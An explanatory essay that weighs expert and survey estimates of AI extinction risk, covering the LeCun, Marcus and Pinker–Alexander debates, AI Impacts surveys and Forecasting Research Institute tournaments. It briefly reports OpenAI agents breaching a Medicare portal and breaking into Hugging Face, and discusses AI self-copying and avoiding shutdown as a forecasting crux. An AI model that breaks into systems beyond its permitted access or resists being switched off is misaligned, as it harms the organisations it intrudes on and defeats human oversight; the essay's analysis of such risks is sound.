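The two approaches lead to different readings of the same incident, in which an OpenAI agent breached a portal of Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) treats the breach as evidence that the real danger is mundane, and Korman thinks the companies' fixation on a coming "machine god" makes that danger worse. Better security might well have stopped the agent, but it wouldn't explain why the agent tried to get in, which is what worries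 people who study alignment.

### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun says in Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) that large language models, which underlie today's leading systems, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs a *world model*, an internal picture of how things behave that lets it predict the results of its actions, and that text alone is a poor way to learn one.

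In talks from 2023 he also offered a simple calculation. A language model writes one piece of text at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces stays on course is:

(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each piece of an answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, an answer of 100 pieces has a 37% chance of being entirely correct, and one of 1,000 pieces has a chance of about 0.004%. By this argument, AI should almost always fail at long tasks.

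The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if a model can't notice and correct its mistakes, and newer systems often can. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) measured tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and found that the length of task AI systems could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every three months since 2024. That growth is hard to reconcile with errors piling up as LeCun described.

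His broader claim is still open. Developers now add so much to language models, including tools and training by trial and error, that people could disagree about whether a future success would refute him. He also has a stake in the answer, because he runs a company developing an alternative. He expects human-level AI eventually and thinks engineers can build goals and guardrails into it, so his near-zero estimate of extinction risk depends on engineers being able to control AI as well as on the limits of language models.

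### Marcus on reliability and timing

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus mainly disputes how soon AGI will arrive. *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* reproduces his summer 2025 list of reasons to reject forecasts of AGI within two or three years. He wrote that language models made things up, broke the rules of chess, reasoned badly and struggled with unfamiliar situations. He also warned about the "last mile", citing self-driving cars, which had managed the streets of Menlo Park, California, a decade earlier but had yet to face a winter in Buffalo.

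Some of the list is now out of date. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI scored below 1% in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Marcus also wrote in 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI outcompeting human scientists and technologists except in menial work such as autocompleting code. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May. The figure is Anthropic's own, but it describes work well beyond autocompleting code.

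His complaint about reliability has held up better. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. It is too early to judge his main prediction, that developers would not solve all these problems within three years, because that period ends in summer 2028.

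Marcus worries about the longer run, and thinks society should work much harder on AI safety and that even ten or twenty years is "not a lot" of time. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Talking Points Memo, Marcus thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon, but found his account of the leading laboratories disconcerting and plausible.

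### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined because he thinks such debates reward clever put-downs, but he set out his objections in writing. Alexander soon replied with his own open letter.

**Is intelligence one thing?** Pinker argues that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a "quantity of power" that rises from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

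Alexander answers that GPT-6 is clearly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his argument assumes only that this trend will continue. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Models that are better at translation also tend to be better at programming and trivia. He admits that AI is still uneven, but expects it to eventually surpass people even at its weakest tasks. He says that progress will level off at some point, but that nobody has given a good reason why it should do so just below human level.

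He also cites a 2017 joke paper that claims to prove machines could never be larger than humans, because size has many dimensions. For example, a snake is long but thin, and a bubble is mostly air. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, even though size has many dimensions.

Alexander is more convincing on this part. A concept with vague boundaries can still allow obvious comparisons, and AI systems' abilities have risen together. But Pinker's point about experiments is separate, and rising benchmark scores don't refute it. A cleverer system might need fewer experiments to develop a weapon or a new industry, but it would probably still need some. Pinker also attacks a belief in omniscience, but Alexander's argument requires only a machine that is smarter than people.

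**How good is Pinker's record?** Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that in a 2022 email debate about GPT-3, Pinker and Marcus were more impressed by its blunders than by its abilities. For example, it could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would get such questions right, and they did. In 2023 Pinker wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". METR's measurements now count against this view.

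Pinker has since acknowledged that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them, according to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家* (2026), a Chinese report on his letter. His record is a good reason to discount his doubts about the next model's abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a very capable model would be dangerous, which none of those tests measured.

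Pinker has long argued that a clever machine would not want to dominate. The introduction to his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, published in a collection on AI, quotes his complaint that AI dystopias project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

Pinker's argument is a good answer to films in which robots resent their masters, but not to instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on a drive to rule. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a desire for power to do it, though Pinker could reply that breaking into a company is far from taking over the world.

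Pinker calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", including the *paperclip maximiser*, an imagined AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. He has argued since *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that a machine clever enough to do this would also understand that nobody wanted it to. The usual reply is that a machine could understand what people want without caring about it, as a fraudster does with his victims. The alignment dispute is about whether training produces machines that do care, and the paperclip example doesn't help to settle it.

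Pinker and Alexander are closer on what people should do about AI than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and he wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight and human control. Alexander wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical scorecard by Robbins (2026), notes that both consider AI dangerous, favour regulation and oppose a ban.

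On 23 November, Pinker returned to the argument in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), which opens with the race ending of *AI 2027*. He points out that its writers had considered 2027 the most likely year, though he acknowledges that their median dates were later. If 2027 passes quietly, that will count against their timing. It would weaken Alexander's estimate less. He gives AI between a one in five and a one in three chance of causing extinction, and that estimate has no date and doesn't depend on this particular story. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", and his complaint has some force because an estimate without a date is hard to check. Narayanan and Kapoor have their own objections to such figures.

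### What happened in 2026

How quickly new abilities change what organisations do is a better test of the ordinary-technology view than test scores are. Narayanan and Kapoor never said that AI would stop improving, so rising scores do not refute their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they complain about readers who began to agree with their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them.

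So far, the figures mostly fit their view. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. There is a similar gap in programming. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Evidently, people who write code faster still have to decide what to build, check it and find users for it.

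AI research itself could be an important exception to slow adoption. An AI company can adopt its own tools immediately, without having to persuade a hospital board or a regulator. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", under human supervision, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. If AI starts to improve AI rapidly, capability could advance far ahead of adoption in the rest of the economy, and slow adoption there would offer much less protection.

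There is no confirmed sign of such a runaway process yet. Anthropic used its own models to make those ratings. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that progress sped up in 2024, but the best score has risen fairly steadily since September of that year, by about 14 points a year. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, and the index could miss a change that had only just begun inside the companies.

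### Two reasons for the same low number

Some people with a low p(doom) still expect a lot from AI. The entrepreneur and Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already exist. Yet Kaplan puts the danger of extinction "right up there with aliens might land tomorrow" in Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*. Marcus, by contrast, gets much of his reassurance from what AI still can't do.

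Two hypothetical sceptics show why the difference matters. One doubts that AI will ever be powerful enough to overthrow humanity. The other expects that it will be, but trusts people to control it. For simplicity, this example assumes that only AI that powerful could cause a catastrophe.

| | Doubts the power | Trusts the controls |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI becomes powerful enough | 4% | 80% |
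| Chance of catastrophe if it does | 50% | 2.5% |
| p(doom) | 2% | 2% |
| p(doom) if such AI arrives | 50% | 2.5% |

Someone who doubts AI's power can reasonably spend most of her effort on fraud, security and jobs. But one discovery would raise her estimate from 2% to 50%, so she should also want independent tests of what AI can do and a plan for stopping quickly. The same discovery would barely change the estimate of someone who trusts the controls. His low estimate depends on those controls working, so he should want to fund alignment research, outside audits and secure laboratories now. He also has more reason to ask who will give the machines their orders, since he expects AI to be powerful and to obey somebody.

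## What surveys of AI researchers found

The people quoted so far chose to speak publicly about AI, so they may not be typical of the field. To learn what AI researchers in general think, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Headlines about the chance of extinction "according to AI researchers" usually come from these surveys.

### The fourth round

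AI Impacts collected the latest survey responses in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. It received 2,052 responses, a rate of about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake.

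The best-known question is about the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with no time limit. In the latest round, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the 2023 round. AI Impacts also uses two other versions of the question. Across all three versions in the latest round, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

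These answers were already old when they were published. The researchers gave them long before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example. AI Impacts also thinks its sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. It is unclear whether newer answers, or more from those companies, would raise or lower the median.

The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should develop. AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Since about half gave catastrophe at least a 10% chance, at least about one researcher in six must have done so without preferring a slower pace. They agreed more about safety research, which 72% wanted to expand.

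### Why the mean is higher than the median

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is the sum of the answers divided by how many there are. If ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16.3%. The two highest answers contribute 12 of those 16.3 points. If the highest answer were 100% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.3% and the median would stay at 5%.

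The real answers follow a similar pattern. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the main question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. The commentator Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for December 2024, which means about a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and about a quarter 25% or more.

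The median is the better guide to what a typical researcher thinks. But someone who has no idea which researcher is right, and so weights them equally, should use the mean. In the invented example, a one in ten chance that the most worried person is right adds seven percentage points to the mean, which the median does not reflect. However, a few careless or extreme answers can move the mean a lot.

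The median doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion changed less than that suggests. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median jumps from one round number to the next. Across the three versions, the median would have fallen below 10% if two respondents in a hundred had written 5% instead. The mean for the main question rose by only about two points.

### Extinction and disempowerment in one number

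An answer of 10% doesn't show how much of that probability is for extinction and how much is for humans surviving without power. Yet according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines about the 2023 round were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, acknowledges the problem in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics. She wanted the question to cover any outcome that would effectively end humanity, whether or not everyone died. She sees some evidence that literal extinction is only a small part of the total, because some respondents described other disasters in their written comments and AI researchers often seem more concerned about issues other than extinction. If she is right, the typical researcher's probability that AI will kill everyone is well below 10%, but nobody can calculate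 it from these answers.

Another question asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Portfolio reports that 83% of researchers thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Around 70% said the same of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. These answers don't show how likely the researchers think each scenario is, and someone who expects very powerful AI only after thirty years would leave it out of their answer.

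### What a change of wording can do

AI Impacts assigns the three versions of its extinction question at random so it can compare the answers. In 2023 the median answer was 5% for the version about AI advances in general, 10% for the version only about disasters caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and 5% for the version with a 100-year limit.

These medians are inconsistent, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Perhaps naming a specific cause made disaster easier to imagine. Adding a deadline didn't change the median. Respondents may have expected any catastrophe to come within a century, or they may not have thought much about the date.

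Grace reasonably takes some reassurance from the same results, because the median was at least 5% whichever version people saw. The answers show that the typical researcher puts the risk at several percent or more, but the answers aren't precise enough to reliably tell 5% from 10%.

Wording makes a much larger difference to forecasts of when AI will match people. In the latest round, researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098, 56 years later.

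Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. To calculate each date, AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers, combines the curves, and reports the year in which the combined curve reaches 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the combining require judgment. But AI Impacts uses the same method for the answers about tasks and the answers about occupations, so the method is unlikely to explain the half-century gap between the dates.

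The gap is puzzling because jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job. Slow adoption, which Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise, doesn't explain the gap, because the question is about when machines could do the jobs, not when employers would use them. A similar gap appeared in 2023, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked in *AI Impacts Survey* whether researchers really expected people to build such AI and then "sit on that for several generations". AI Impacts doesn't know the reason for the gap, though it thinks the different definitions and wording contribute.

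Changes over time are easier to interpret because AI Impacts has kept its questions nearly identical. The forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest survey. Comparing surveys by different groups is riskier. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040–2050. That range is similar to the latest AI Impacts result, but the two surveys had different respondents and used different definitions.

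The format in which people state a probability may affect the number they give. Grace discusses a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then had to give their probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than usual, a change that would turn 5% into about 1 in 20 million.

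Grace doubts that researchers who write 5% mean something as small as one in a million. Someone who believed the chance was that low would be more likely to enter 0% or 1%, and researchers who have thought a lot about the subject don't give lower figures than the rest. She also knows of only one study that found this effect. Her reply is convincing on these points, but the experiment still suggests that some people have no settled probability in mind before someone asks for one.

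### The dispute over the 2023 survey

The Scientific American article criticised how AI Impacts framed its questions, the survey's sponsors and the low response rate. Grace answers all three points. She says AI Impacts tested its questions on people who explained aloud how they understood them. Half of the respondents also answered a question about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction.

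Grace says that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so AI Impacts has little reason to please its funders. Much of the money goes to respondents, whom AI Impacts pays about $50 each so that people without a strong interest in the subject will take part too.

AI Impacts' survey had a response rate of 15% in 2023 and about 10% in 2024. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was only about 10%.

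A low response rate distorts the results only if those who respond think differently from those who don't. In 2023, about 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. In a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano estimated that the true share would be only about 20% if researchers with this view were three times as likely to respond as the others.

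The same correction would reduce the latest figure from 51% to about 26%. This would be right only if about 20% of worried researchers responded, compared with about 7% of the others. The median would then be below 10%, but a quarter of the field would still put the risk at 10% or more.

Grace thinks a bias that large is very unlikely. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because the extinction questions annoyed them. She also found a bias in the opposite direction. Researchers whose first degree was from Asia were less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe.

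Her best evidence comes from a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of machines smarter than people. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" also had a median of 5%, so people with a strong interest in AI safety can't have produced the result on their own. Some bias is still possible, because even among people who had hardly thought about the subject, the more worried ones may have been more likely to respond.

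The same evidence shows that the median reflects little special knowledge of the risk. Only about 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the subject. The rest have useful knowledge of how to build AI systems, but many had barely considered what would happen if those systems became smarter than people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that no expert has a track record of predicting AGI.

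Grace argues that the answers disprove the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried. She doesn't claim that they are a reliable forecast, but she argues that governments have to act on somebody's guesses about the future anyway. The survey is good evidence that some people who work in AI are worried, even if its sample is somewhat biased.

### Asking other experts

Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety and their reactions to common arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Even so, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

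Only 21% of the experts Field surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence, a central step in Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, though some of the others may have known the idea without knowing its name. The least worried respondents also tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them. Field's survey can't separate these explanations.

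People who work full-time on AI risk give much higher estimates. In February 2026, leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

These 59 people know the arguments far better than most AI researchers. But many of them presumably chose this work because they already thought the risk was high, and someone who examined the arguments and found them weak would be unlikely to attend. The outcome they were asked about may also differ slightly from the one in the AI Impacts survey. The published question names no cause, so some answers may include a few percentage points for pandemics or nuclear war.

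*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), also produced a figure of 10%, but for a far smaller disaster. It is a *Delphi study*, in which experts normally answer in several rounds and see a summary of the group's views in between. The 272 participants came from 37 countries and included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial research contributions. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, which let them express uncertainty.

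NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports an MIT forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years unless people introduce more safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so a disaster could meet this definition without threatening humanity. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000. The forecast therefore provides almost no information about the risk of extinction.

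Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern in an open question. This appears to be a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which Grace criticises for its 4% response rate and its unclear method of choosing whom to invite. The 3% doesn't contradict AI Impacts' figures, because a researcher can give extinction a substantial probability and still worry more about something else.

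The newest poll, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, had a small sample of 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech reports in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* that 30% found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

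Playtech's headline is that almost 40% of respondents want to slow the development of advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favour slowing or stopping it, apparently from the same poll. Both can be right, because Sandle's figure includes people who want to stop altogether. Both figures are higher than the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, but the poll's sample is small and its question was different, so this is weak evidence that researchers have changed their minds.

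### How much of the spread comes from the survey

Surveys that ask about extinction or permanent disempowerment are the easiest to compare. The table also includes results from Kauk, who asked 241 language models AI Impacts' main question in November 2026.

| Who answered | Deadline | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | None | 10% | 18.3% |
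| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Language models, November 2026 | None | 10% | 10.2% |

The language models' estimates varied far less than people's, with the middle 90% falling between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models probably reproduce what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys, so their estimates are not independent evidence. Someone who asks several chatbots about the risk could wrongly conclude that experts agree on about 10%.

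Estimates vary considerably with the group surveyed. The safety leaders' median is two and a half times that of AI researchers, and forecasters chosen for their past accuracy give much lower figures than either group. The wording of the question also matters, since naming loss of control as the cause doubled the median in 2023. These effects could easily explain the difference between a headline with a figure of 5% and one with 10% or 25%.

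Researchers from the same conferences and journals gave very different answers when AI Impacts asked them similar questions. About a quarter answered 1% or less, and another quarter answered 25% or more. Some may have understood "disempowerment" differently, and some were probably guessing. But a better questionnaire would not remove a gap that large, because many of these researchers disagree about how powerful AI will become and whether people can control it.

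## What forecasting tournaments and expert panels found

Few of the researchers who answered these surveys have a track record in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has therefore compared experts with *superforecasters*, people who have been unusually accurate in contests to predict events a few months or years away. It also gives participants time to argue with each other, which people filling in a questionnaire can't do.

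### A tournament that rewarded persuasion

FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others studied subjects such as biology or existential risk in general.

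*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the debate worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up entirely of superforecasters or entirely of experts. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated and forecast again. FRI rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for written explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants could gain by sharing evidence the others lacked but not by talking them into a wrong answer.

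The organisers hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would together produce good predictions that everyone could accept. As Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, in most categories of risk this did not happen. The groups were furthest apart on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, FRI's report on a later project, give these medians:

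| What AI causes by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts also gave higher figures than the superforecasters for extinction from other causes, but those gaps were much smaller.

Some observers blamed the tournament itself. Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted that he had been unprepared to explain his own view to intelligent people who thought AI was mostly hype. Another participant saw the discussion dwindle over the months.

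The two groups often agreed about near-term AI but disagreed about what would follow over the rest of the century, so better discussion of the near term would probably not have closed the gap. FRI had no way to show either group that it was wrong about the later period.

### Why nobody can score an extinction forecast

Forecasting contests commonly use the *Brier score*, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

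This scoring does not reward honest forecasts of extinction. If humanity survives to 2100, a forecast of 0.38% scores about 0.00001 and a forecast of 3% scores 0.0009. Lower scores are better, so the 0.38% forecast beats the 3% one, and a forecast of zero would have done better still. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the higher forecast as the better one. A participant who cared only about her score should therefore answer zero, whatever she believes.

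Waiting until 2100 would not settle the matter either. Suppose someone starts out evenly divided between believing the 0.38% forecast and the 3% forecast. If humanity survives the century, her confidence in the lower forecast should rise only to:

0.9962 / (0.9962 + 0.97) = 50.7%

If an outsider thought extinction forecasts as far apart as 0.1% and 25% were equally likely to be right, humanity's survival through this century would raise her confidence in the lower one only from 50% to about 57%. We can tell good weather forecasters from bad ones because they make thousands of forecasts, but a forecast of extinction this century can be checked only once.

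For distant questions, FRI has used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting what other careful forecasters will say. If those forecasters are trying hard to find the truth, a good way to predict their answers is to try to find it too. The method produces scores within weeks and gives people a reason to understand their opponents. But it measures knowledge of other forecasters, not of AI. Someone who privately puts extinction at 20% but knows that superforecasters will say about 0.4% gets the best score by writing 0.4%. If the whole group shares a mistake, the method rewards people for predicting it.

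### How the forecasters did on earlier questions

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, so the Forecasting Research Institute could also check which participants had been right. The results are in its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

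| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these four results a probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The superforecasters had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

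The experts were further off than the superforecasters about climate technology, where progress was slower than either group expected. In 2024, for example, machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The median superforecaster had predicted 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they tended to expect faster change in general.

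Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But the typical participant did no better than a simple rule that assumes nothing will change, or one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules are hard to beat on such questions. The participants' median forecast was considerably more accurate than most individual forecasts, but it did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

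FRI then divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on extinction. The most accurate group was neither more nor less worried than the others, and every correlation between accuracy and worry was close to zero. Neither the worried experts nor the superforecasters can therefore cite better forecasting accuracy as a reason to trust their view over the other's.

The check is still weak. With only 38 questions, luck explains part of the differences between people's scores, which could hide a real but modest correlation. The questions were also mostly about what machines can do or what things will cost, not about whether people can control machines. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

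### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In April and May 2023, FRI tried again with fewer people and more time. It used an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The report came out in 2024.

FRI recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 concerned participants, mostly researchers who work on AI safety or know the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated online and held regular video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's position. The sceptics also questioned AI risk specialists, including some from DeepMind.

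The main question was whether AI would cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2100. FRI defined this as either human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below one million, or world output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. It would not count if AI permanently ruled over a billion people who lived comfortably. One concerned participant therefore lowered their estimate after deciding that an AI takeover without such a catastrophe was more likely than they had thought.

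| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so these medians don't show what experts in general think. The debate also explains little of the small movement between the medians. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

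Alexander's explanation, that people had not had time to understand the arguments, looks weaker after this. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that deeper misunderstandings may have remained, and some participants complained that the other group had misread them. But the two sides still disagreed by a factor of more than 100, even though the sceptics knew about instrumental convergence and the difficulty of alignment, and the concerned participants knew the sceptics' point that killing literally everyone is hard.

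When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 1% and 32%. Disagreement about whether a few people would survive therefore does not explain the gap either.

### The best crux and how little it explained

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be resolved by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four.

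A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important, because even an alarming event is of little use if everyone is sure it won't happen. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the outside world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%.

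Two participants, whom the report calls Blake and Yael, show how much the answer would help. The table gives their probabilities of existential catastrophe.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding, and Yael 31.5%. FRI's way of averaging the two gives about 22.2%. The gap they should expect after learning the answer is therefore:

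0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

That is about one point less than before. On FRI's logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction is about 5%. Most of it would come from the case in which METR doesn't find these abilities and Yael becomes less worried. If METR did find them, she and Blake would disagree more than they did before.

Part of the reason is that if a person's beliefs are consistent, her probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold later. A sceptic at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that she will later reach 1% or more, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Anyone that confident has to expect most new evidence to barely change her forecast.

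The groups also wanted different evidence. For each, the most informative near-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. For the sceptics, it was whether the estimate of the tournament's median superforecaster would reach 5% by 2030. Some popular questions, such as whether American economic growth would average 4% a year or whether the government would require safety tests, made no difference to the typical member of either group.

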